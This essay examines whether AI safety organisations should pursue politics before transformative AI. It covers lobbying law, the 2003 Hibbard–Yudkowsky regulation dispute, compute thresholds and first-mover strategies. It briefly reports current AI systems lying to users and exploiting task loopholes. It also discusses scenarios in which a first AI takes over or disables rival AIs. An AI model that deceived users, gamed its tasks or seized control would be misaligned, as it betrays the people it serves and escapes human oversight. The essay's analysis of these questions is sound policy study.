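# Whether AI safety organisations should engage in politics before transformative AI

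## What the question is and the forms political action takes

People who expect advanced artificial intelligence to be dangerous disagree about whether they should seek political power before it arrives. Some hold that a small, careful group does more good by doing research, advising the companies that build AI or building it first, and that politics wastes effort and makes enemies. Others answer that somebody else will build it carelessly unless governments intervene, which they will not do without being asked. The disagreement goes back at least to 2003, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether the state should regulate AI.

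The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether a movement that stays out of politics can affect who builds advanced AI. The second is whether stopping others from building it unsafely requires political action. Answering the first does not settle the second, because a research group may influence the leading company but not its rivals. Political action may also be necessary and still fail, so showing that nothing else would work does not show that a campaign is worthwhile.

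### Terms and actors

The AI at issue is usually "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways:

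- It can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, in the world of 2016.
- It is itself the driver of the transition, for instance as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The rough version is based on effects, so observers might not be sure that AI was transformative until the transition was under way. The detailed version relies more on abilities, which people can test earlier. Under either version, a group that plans to act before transformative AI cannot know exactly how long it has. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, by 2036.

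Many campaigners use the term "superintelligence" instead, meaning an intellect far better than humans at nearly everything. This is narrower than transformative AI, because an AI that only read the scientific literature and designed experiments would not be superintelligent but could be transformative if it sped up science enough.

A developer is a company, government or other group that builds the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are examples. A safety organisation is a body whose main stated purpose is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The oldest discussed here is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under another name, to speed AI up. By about 2003 he had concluded that greater intelligence would not bring better morals, and the institute turned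 to alignment, the problem of giving AI systems aims that fit human values.

For most of the next two decades, MIRI did research and spoke mainly to technical people. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and officials had received their warnings better than expected. MIRI now calls for a halt to all AI development until someone has solved alignment.

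The other organisations differ in how much of their work is political. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) combines research, field-building and advocacy, according to CAIS's *About us*. ControlAI, a nonprofit, briefs legislators and wants a prohibition on superintelligence. PauseAI Global (2026) describes itself as a citizens' movement and seeks a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards exist.

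Anthropic is hard to classify. It is clearly a developer, but *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, places its political money in the "AI Safety" faction: the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network wants binding rules for the leading developers. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, rejects any division of AI companies into good and bad ones, arguing in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that all the frontier companies take part in the same race to the bottom. If Anthropic counts as a safety organisation, the safety movement already practises electoral politics on a large scale, with a developer's commercial interests involved. Otherwise, much of the movement's apparent political influence belongs to a commercial developer.

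### From advice to protest

The main forms of political action, from least to most political, are technical advice to officials, public education, lobbying for a bill, spending on elections and mass protest. This rough order is based on how openly a group applies pressure and how far it reaches beyond the people who already hold power.

Technical advisers supply expertise and leave the decision to officials. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, recruited technical staff from the leading companies to evaluate AI models. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees for their probability of doomsday. Staying out of politics at this level means declining such invitations and publishing papers instead. The drawback is that officials will still take advice from someone,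 and developers have a strong incentive to offer it.

Public education addresses everyone else. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, without proposing any law. Public education is hard to separate from campaigning, though. In March of that year, Yudkowsky explained the danger in a *Time* article that was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and he also demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new models. An organisation that abstains from public education writes only for specialists, as MIRI mostly did before 2023. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, disagreed with MIRI's change of strategy partly because she expected technical arguments put to government scientists, regulators and decision makers inside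 the companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments put to the public.

Lobbying starts when a group asks legislators for a law. The Center for AI Policy's mission was to urge the US Congress, directly and openly, to pass strong AI safety legislation. In Britain, ControlAI has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians since November 2024. It also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Such private member's bills rarely become law, and MPs often propose them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). So drafting a bill can also be a way to educate the public. A group that abstains from lobbying can describe the danger to anyone, but it does not back any particular bill.

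Election spending tries to influence who holds office. Donors have to choose between the candidates in each race, whereas a lobbyist can give both parties the same briefing. AI-focused committees spent $72.3 million in the 2026 midterms, according to the count Gage reports. A group can stay out of elections and still do a great deal of other political work, such as lobbying whoever wins.

Mass protest relies on numbers and attention, while the other forms of political action rely on access or money. PauseAI held its first public action outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and in May 2024 it organised protests in thirteen countries. In 2025 the activist Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Such protests can put pressure on a developer directly, without waiting for a legislature to act. People who reject protest often favour what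 Transformer calls the "inside game", which means working in AI companies, government and think tanks. Some of them may lobby every week and still think the movement should keep out of politics.

"Staying out of politics" can mean taking no part even in a Senate forum, or just not joining marches. The two sides disagree about whether organisations should abstain from lobbying, elections and popular campaigns while working on safety by other means. Abstention in this sense still allows them to advise officials and explain the risk in public.

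### What the law allows

US tax law instead focuses on candidates and legislation, so endorsing one candidate can do a charity more legal harm than holding a large protest outside an AI company.

MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) bars all such charities from supporting or opposing a candidate, directly or indirectly. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* allows voter education and registration drives if they favour no candidate. However, the legislative attorney Justin Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that a voter guide may show bias by covering only the issues its publisher cares about. A safety charity that graded candidates on AI alone would run that risk.

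Two churches and two religious nonprofits sued to overturn the ban, but a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), the plaintiffs have appealed, and the IRS plans new guidance on religious bodies. That guidance would not allow AI safety charities to endorse candidates.

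Lobbying is lawful for a charity so long as it forms "no substantial part" of its activities. The statute does not define "substantial", and courts look at the whole pattern of an organisation's work. A charity that wants a firm number can elect the expenditure test in section 501(h), although Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have done so. The test allows a falling share of each successive slice of spending, with a tighter limit inside it for grassroots lobbying, which means appeals to the public about legislation. For a charity that spends $2 million a year on its exempt purposes, the sums are:

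| Slice of spending | All lobbying | Allowance | Grassroots lobbying | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | 3.75% | $18,750 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | 2.5% | $12,500 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 | 1.25% | $6,250 |
| Total | | $250,000 | | $62,500 |

The charity may spend up to an eighth of its budget on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that amount on urging the public to lobby. If it spent $300,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $50,000 excess, or $12,500. It would lose its tax exemption only if its lobbying spending normally exceeded 150% of the cap, here $375,000 a year. The IRS generally judges this over four years.

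Larger charities can spend a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives an absolute ceiling of $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million of total spending. A charity spending $100 million could therefore use only 1% of it for lobbying.

Much of what safety charities do, including most technical advice and public education, falls outside the cap on lobbying. Testimony at a legislature's official request is generally not lobbying, and neither is nonpartisan research or discussion of a broad social issue that does not address specific legislation. But courts have sometimes treated appeals to the public on general policy as lobbying even when they named no bill. MIRI has acknowledged that its charitable status somewhat limits its policy work, and it cooperates with organisations that have more freedom.

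That freedom usually comes from section 501(c)(4), which covers advocacy nonprofits. The IRS lets these organisations make lobbying their primary activity if the legislation relates to their purposes. They may also do election work as long as it is not their primary activity, though they may owe tax on the money. Many groups pair a charity with a 501(c)(4). CAIS, for example, has a sister 501(c)(4) called the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Supreme Court pointed to this kind of pairing in 1983, when it upheld the limit on lobbying by charities in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. The justices reasoned that Congress had declined to subsidise lobbying but had not silenced anyone. It is safer for a charity to set up the second organisation early, because a charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4).

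According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, but it may not give money to candidates or parties, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* states that it also may not coordinate its spending with a candidate or party. Individuals, companies and unions may contribute without limit, but the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations as prohibited contributors.

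These rules apply to each organisation separately. A movement with enough money can run a charity for research, an advocacy nonprofit for bills and a super PAC for elections, so the law seldom forces it to stay out of politics. The rules restrict a small group with one legal entity and one budget far more.

In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* allows charities to campaign for changes in the law if the campaigning serves the charity's purpose and does not become its reason for existing. It forbids any support for a party or candidate. In Scotland, under OSCR's *When does electoral law apply to charities?* (2025), a charity must also register with the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 on regulated campaign activity.

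### Chronology

- 2001: Hibbard publishes "Super-Intelligent Machines"; Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*.
- 2003: Hibbard and Yudkowsky argue over regulating AI.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- May 2016: Karnofsky defines transformative AI.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: Heads of leading developers sign the statement on extinction risk.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
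- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit; PauseAI protests outside.
- May 2024: PauseAI protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit.
- 2024: The European Union adopts the AI Act.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047.
- November 2024: ControlAI begins briefing UK legislators.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- August 2025: The super PAC network Leading the Future launches.
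- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; California enacts SB 53.
- March 2026: PauseAI Global issues its charter.
- September 2026: Sobel introduces the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.
- 3 November 2026: The United States holds its midterm elections.
- 3 December 2026: Post-election spending reports fall due at the FEC.

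## The 2003 dispute over regulating AI

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about *Creating Friendly AI*, a document mostly about software design that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, later renamed MIRI) circulated in April 2001. In it, Yudkowsky described how to build a "Friendly AI", which would be benevolent because it wanted to be and would stay so while it rewrote its own code. Policy took up 34 of the document's roughly 740 kilobytes, according to the contents list that Yudkowsky (2001) posted in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* The list marked the policies of regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus.

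### The policy chapter of 2001

Yudkowsky objected to regulation mainly because he thought it would replace better judgement with worse. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness, while a committee would enforce whatever sounded most plausible to its members. In his view, a review board could help only if some leading project was even less competent than the board, and that benefit would have to outweigh the trouble the board caused everyone else.

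He also predicted that unbreakable restraints, on the model of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would sound plausible, and nearly every proposal he had heard was for one. He thought restraints were beside the point, because once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly its makers have already lost. But a court could check for a restraint, but not whether the programmers had understood what they were doing. He compared this to a law ordering programmers to write modular code, meaning code in separable parts. Programmers who did not grasp the idea would write code that only looked modular.

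Relinquishment meant never developing AI at all, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in *Wired* in 2000. Yudkowsky thought this close to impossible. Even if most countries banned AI, he argued, computing power would keep growing, bringing AI within reach of non-compliant nations, then factions, and finally a lone hacker. A ban would therefore put the people who cared least about safety in the lead. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide ban should first get rid of nuclear weapons, as a test case.

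Selective support meant choosing the technology one prefers and speeding it up. The institute did this by starting its own AI project, publishing its theory and trying to persuade other projects to adopt it. Yudkowsky argued that supporters of this policy do not need a threshold amount of political power before they see any benefit, and this argument is still the core of the case for abstention. A research group can produce some research with half the money it wanted, whereas a campaign to pass a law fails if it falls ten votes short.

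The weakness of selective support is that it does not bind anyone who is not persuaded. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that if computing power became so plentiful that careless projects could move faster than careful ones, humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. Selective support can also involve politics. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis likewise rejected prohibition and heavy regulation, because rival states would gain a military advantage from AI and no state could stop individuals from researching it. He wanted the US government to fund Friendly AI research instead, which would require someone to lobby for the money.

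Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, thinks the claim that the best researchers would take care of safety has not held up. In its treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence.

### Hibbard's argument

Hibbard worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin. On 9 May 2003 he posted a critique to two mailing lists where people discussed advanced AI. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. His argument can be put as five premises and a conclusion:

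1. Individual researchers will have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them will want AI to serve everyone.
2. Wealthy organisations will get hold of those ideas, because researchers will publish them, sell them or produce them for hire. Governments may also seize them, as happened with cryptography in the 1970s.
3. The most powerful AIs will run on the $5 billion computers of those organisations and not on researchers' $5,000 desktops.
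4. The organisations will therefore set the AIs' values. Corporations will choose profit, and governments will choose political and military power.
5. The public has generally protected itself against such interests through mass movements and elected government.
6. So only a strong public movement that drives government regulation, with an agency to monitor development, can make these organisations build AI for the benefit of all.

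The premises about money and hardware have held up well. Frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, as Scher and colleagues point out, and large companies own most of them. The premise about values needs correcting, because companies decide what they want their systems to value but cannot reliably make the systems value it. Nobody can adjust a model's internal numbers by hand to give it a particular goal.

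The weakest step in Hibbard's argument is his conclusion that only a public movement could restrain powerful organisations. He showed that they would need restraining, but he did not examine alternatives such as developers agreeing among themselves or officials acting on expert advice without a movement behind them. His answer of 11 May 2003 was more careful about the odds of success. In it he said he had never claimed that politics would make AI safe, only that AI would certainly be unsafe without it.

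### Yudkowsky's reply and the six assumptions

Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied on 10 May that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger is people doing it by accident. He argued that giving an AI any chosen set of values is extremely hard, and that someone who can do it can just as easily give the AI values that represent humanity fairly. He did not believe that a person with such deep understanding would use it for something as petty as profit. He thought that anyone who tried to build a profit-seeking AI without that understanding would get something other than what they asked for, with fatal results. Organisations that fought over the AI's values would, in his view, only be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

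Guidelines do not help much if the danger is error. Yudkowsky said he could not write any that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them from scratch.

This reply depends on error and self-interest being separate causes, which they often are not. A company can know that its methods are unreliable and still cut its testing short because a rival is close behind. Hibbard made this point later that month, when he wrote that even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives. Scher and colleagues describe today's developers as stuck in a collective action problem, and report that Elon Musk indicated he joined the race because he believed it would go on without him. A government could prevent some errors by changing the incentives, even without understanding how an AI's mind works. The public could therefore have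 a reason to regulate even if Yudkowsky is right that nobody would gain from an unsafe AI.

He also listed six assumptions about AI that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected them all. Hibbard denied holding several of them. Some of the six have held up better than others.

1. *AIs are just powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.* Hibbard replied that he had never said "short-term". People do mostly use AI as a tool in 2026, but the assumption is false as stated. Current systems pursue long tasks with little supervision, and some lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts.

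2. *An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory.* Hibbard more or less accepted this, adding that efficient algorithms mattered too and that powerful organisations would always learn the important ones. He was largely right. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. "Proportional" is too strong, though, since better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve.

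3. *There is no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI, and everyone's technology advances at about the same rate.* Hibbard asked where Yudkowsky had got this from. It has been a good description so far, because AI arrived through a series of models from several competing companies. It may not stay true. AI systems already write a substantial share of the code at some large technology companies, and if they take over AI research itself, progress could speed up within months.

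4. *Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem.* Hibbard said he had never called it easy. Yudkowsky was right that it is hard. Developers still cannot stop users from talking models into forbidden behaviour, which should be a much easier problem than aligning a superintelligence.

5. *Government workers can look at an AI design and tell whether it is safe.* Hibbard pointed to the officials who oversee nuclear power stations. This assumption is false for now, and equally false of the companies' own engineers, since no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Officials can still test how a model behaves and count the chips in a building.

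6. *There are variables that matter to society, that officials can understand, and over which the public's conflict with the developers matters more than the developers' greater competence.* Hibbard's examples were AIs that enrich their owners at everyone else's expense and AIs built to win wars. Such variables clearly exist, and surveillance and mass unemployment are two more areas where they matter. Whether they outweigh the developers' competence depends on how likely a fatal error is and on whether the developers' competence is enough to prevent one, and people still disagree about both.

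I think the second assumption supports regulation, and so far the third does too. I think the fourth and fifth count against the kind of regulation Hibbard later proposed, which needed inspectors to verify an AI's values.

### How fast AI would arrive

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, thought the real disagreement was about speed. In a "hard takeoff", one AI improves itself to far beyond human level before anyone can react. In a "soft takeoff", AI improves gradually, leaving time for inspection and review. Another participant, Durant Schoon (2003), defended the institute by asking readers to plan for the worst case, a rapid ascent that nobody could control, in which regulatory guidelines would be no help. Yudkowsky said he was worried only about AIs capable of such a jump. If AI turned out to involve ordinary social disputes that governments could understand, he might write it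 off as "ordinary politics".

That is a large concession, because it makes his opposition to regulation depend on a forecast. Hibbard forecast the opposite in his long message of 26 May 2003. He thought that real machine intelligence was decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before the singularity, when intelligence would rise very quickly to very high levels. So he held something close to the third assumption, although he had bristled at it.

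His timetable also made him more cautious than his critique suggested. He wrote that regulation would be counter-productive at that stage of research, and that political pressure for it would come only when machines began to surprise people. He expected the public to be frightened then, which would make unregulated AI politically impossible. He was half right, because public alarm can lead to rules that don't last. Governments did react within a year of ChatGPT's release, but President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order 15 months after Biden signed it.

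In the same message, Hibbard answered the objection that regulation would slow the honest projects and let the dishonest ones win. He said that having to hide their computers and staff would slow outlaw projects even more, and that the government could give a safe project resources no outlaw could match. He called countries that refused to regulate "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the world would become more democratic and cooperative in time, and he thought that democracies, being richer, might create a safe singularity before anyone could create an unsafe one elsewhere. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a ban was technically impossible.

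### The challenge and the draft regulation

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said that none of them had yet managed to do so. Hibbard replied on 29 May, first admitting that he had no experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement. He argued for regulation on the grounds that having none would be dangerous, and then offered a draft rule.

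The rule covered any machine that could perform at least N mathematical operations per second and could learn, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. Such a machine had to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", the thing its learning would reward. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard wanted N to be high enough that the rule would not cover ordinary applications, and low enough that no machine below the threshold could be much more intelligent than a human. He guessed 10^15, based on various experts' opinions.

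He described two ways to enforce this. Under the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit, apart from harmless applications granted an exemption. Under the looser version, private projects could also get licences, but inspectors would be embedded in their design teams and the designers would have to prove compliance. Both versions relied on the fact that few factories make chips, although chips themselves are everywhere. Manufacturers would build a control into every chip above a certain power to stop it working in a large cluster that lacked an inspection certificate. The most powerful chips would go only to certified centres. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would create international inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

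This was a serious answer to the part of the challenge about enforcement, but it left the required value open to objection. Yudkowsky objected the same day that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could drug people, or replace them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins that displayed the signs. The AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to do this. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that an intelligent machine would come to understand happiness as family, freedom, health and meaningful work, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

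In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that an AI of this design would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He added that his original aim had been mainly political. Still, if Congress had adopted his draft in 2003, the law would have required a design that he rejected nine years later. Yudkowsky had said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. The two experts disagreed about whether the law should require or prohibit the same design, which is good evidence for the claim in *Creating Friendly AI* that legislators should not choose between theories of safe AI.

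### Compute limits then and now

The number in the draft can be compared with current compute thresholds, but the units differ. Hibbard limited a machine's speed. Modern thresholds usually limit the total computation used to train a model, which is speed multiplied by time. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine running at exactly Hibbard's limit would need

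10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds,

or about 3,200 years, to do that much. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has much lower thresholds:

| Training threshold | Effect of exceeding it | Time needed at 10^15 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | Approval and monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty | About 116 days |
| 10^24 operations | Prohibition under MIRI's proposed treaty | About 32 years |
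| 10^26 operations | Coverage by California's SB 53 | About 3,200 years |

One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, runs at roughly 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision often used for training, so a rule meant to cover machines more intelligent than people would now cover a single chip. To finish a 10^26-operation run in 100 days, a developer needs about 11,600 H100s at full speed, or 23,000 at a more realistic half speed. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, which puts the cost of 23,000 at about $700 million. Hibbard greatly underestimated how much computing power would be dangerous, but he was roughly right about who would be able to afford it.

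In 2003 the limit would have restrained almost nobody. Hibbard's example of a place where machine intelligence might appear was a computing centre that ran at 4×10^13 operations per second, a twenty-fifth of his limit. His controls on individual chips started at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of that limit, because he thought 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for anyone's graphics and sound. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That puts an ordinary PC at least 100 times above the level where Hibbard's chip controls started. Without amendment, his rule would have ended up restricting the sale of home computers, and officials would have spent their time granting exemptions.

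A fixed limit can also become too loose. One of Hibbard's "wild cards" was that some project might reach human-level intelligence with just 10^11 operations per second. Scher and colleagues have the same worry about their own figures, since a model trained with 10^24 operations will be more capable in a few years than one trained with that much today. A model can also do better by computing for longer when someone uses it, and a limit on training does not count that computation. A study on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* in August 2026 examined what this trend means for training thresholds.

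Hibbard's numerical limit is outdated, but his methods of enforcement are still relevant. The MIRI treaty also relies on the small number of chip makers, monitored facilities for large clusters, inspections and mechanisms on the chips themselves. It caps unmonitored clusters at the equivalent of 16 H100s, only about 16 times Hibbard's limit. This suggests that people who want to regulate a technology early should work out how officials would measure and inspect it, and leave the numbers to a body that can change them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the nuclear regime as a precedent, in which the IAEA handles details of this kind outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft still includes best-guess figures in its text to make the proposal feel concrete.

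Yudkowsky's institute has thus proposed the kind of specific rule he once challenged others to name, but its position still differs from Hibbard's. Scher and colleagues still hold that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. They conclude that governments should stop its development, which both Yudkowsky and Hibbard thought impossible in 2003. Such a ban requires officials to count chips and restrict some research, but not to recognise a safe design.

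### The charge of contempt

In a note he later added to his critique, Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public. This attitude reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always cause misery when they get power.

He cited two messages. In one, Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, and that "the masses" did not deserve Hibbard's faith. The charge fits this message well. In the other, dated 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky mainly criticised Congress, which he thought could not understand how little it knew. He wrote that democracy confers "faith and the illusion of infallibility", and that people with the voters' indignation behind them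 lack the humility to survive the singularity. Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

Yudkowsky's other writings contain a better defence than that message did. He did not want to impose his own values on the future. He had told Hibbard that it would be unfair for any one person or civilisation to leave a permanent mark on the next billion years, and that a Friendly AI should represent the whole species and be able to improve morally, as people do. He had also objected to regulation on ethical grounds in 2001, arguing that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process. So he could say that he was the one declining to coerce anybody. But the public would have had no say in whether the AI actually represented them, and no way to undo a mistake.

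Hibbard returned to this in 2006, when the institute's allies were organising a Singularity Summit at Stanford. He complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that no speaker seemed likely to argue for regulation. James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, agreed in a reply on the extropy-chat list that the subject had received too little attention. Hughes thought moderate rules could prevent calls for a complete ban, which gave even AI enthusiasts a reason to engage in politics.

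In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked whether SIAI intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react, and, if not, how anyone could enforce a Friendly design except through government. Yudkowsky had nearly answered this before the dispute began. In *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, he wrote that coercion would only make matters worse, and that all he could do was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be the first to build it. This plan would protect everyone only if a small nonprofit beat organisations with billion-dollar computers and the first AI was powerful enough to stop all the others.

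## When a small group can do without politics

How reasonable that plan was depends on how many people have to cooperate for it to work. Yudkowsky (2008) took up this question in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorted plans for reducing a risk by the cooperation they need:

- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task.
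- A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the members of the United Nations, to behave in a particular way.
- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single defector or small group can defeat it.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought a majoritarian strategy could work for people with decades to work and some luck, though he warned that history books mostly cover the movements that had an impact. He usually found local strategies the most plausible, because raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. He classed speeding up a desirable technology as a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one as majoritarian, and halting one as usually unanimous.

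People cannot simply pick the kind of plan they prefer. If one careless project can destroy the world, a plan that makes most projects careful will not save it, however well its supporters carry it out.

### The case for abstention, premise by premise

A group that wants to stay out of politics and still make AI safe for everyone needs four things to be true:

1. There is a first-mover effect, so the first AI to pass some threshold of ability settles the outcome for everyone.
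2. A small group can build that AI before anyone else.
3. The group can make it safe at the first attempt.
4. Afterwards, no rival can undo the result.

If all the premises are true, the group does not need to win any votes. Yudkowsky treated protection against rivals as part of the first-mover effect, but an AI might be able to destroy humanity without being able to protect it. The table shows what follows if one premise fails and the others hold. The rows on the first-mover effect and on rivals follow his chapter, and the other two extend his reasoning.

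| Premise that fails | What is true instead | Strategy left |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover effect | No single AI can do catastrophic damage | Majoritarian: get most AIs built safely. Local, if one Friendly AI and human institutions can hold off any number of bad ones |
| Small group arrives first | Somebody else's AI settles the outcome | Local, if the group can win over the leading developer; otherwise majoritarian, through law |
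| Safe at the first attempt | The winner causes the catastrophe | Slow or halt everyone: majoritarian if most states can impose this on the rest, unanimous if they cannot |
| No rival can undo the result | Every new project is another chance of disaster | Unanimous, unless governments can do the policing that the AI cannot |

Yudkowsky expected a first-mover effect because an AI that improves itself might behave like a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each fission sets off k more on average. Suppose that each improvement to an AI likewise leads to k more. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, and then the process dies out. If k is 1.0006, as it was in Enrico Fermi's first reactor in 1942, the process keeps growing. The neutron intensity in that reactor doubled every two minutes.

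The speed also depends on how long each generation takes. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,200 generations. A generation of Fermi's neutrons took a tenth of a second, but if a round of AI research takes a week, 1,200 rounds take 23 years. An AI could therefore pass the critical point without giving its owner a decisive lead. Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it is compared with the doubling time. A developer six months ahead of a rival on the same path has twice the rival's ability if ability doubles every six months, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

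No developer has had a lead like that. In his debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI projects to advance together by trading and copying each other's work, and they mostly have. But informed people increasingly expect a jump. *AI #194*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario after the evaluation group METR reported in late 2026 on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz thought many people had revised their forecasts too far, and told readers to prepare for a fairly normal 2029 as well. Even in a close race, moving first could be decisive. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, two AIs are only hours apart in reaching molecular nanotechnology, and the first to get there disables the other.

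The original premise that a small group could build transformative AI first has become less plausible. Yudkowsky thought that understanding mattered more than hardware, and he did not expect careful researchers to need the supercomputers of their day. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, more than 5,000 times the $100 million in his example. A charity that lives on donations cannot match that spending, and a small group of founders can do so only with backing from investors, who then gain some control over the project.

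MIRI had loosened this premise by October 2013, when Yudkowsky and his colleagues discussed strategy with Karnofsky and with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky summed up the mission as "just go do it". He added that another project could do the work instead of MIRI, provided it had shown far more concern from the start than any existing project. He had little hope that showing results to a careless project that was about to destroy the world would help. The plan therefore still needed a project that thought much as MIRI did to finish first.

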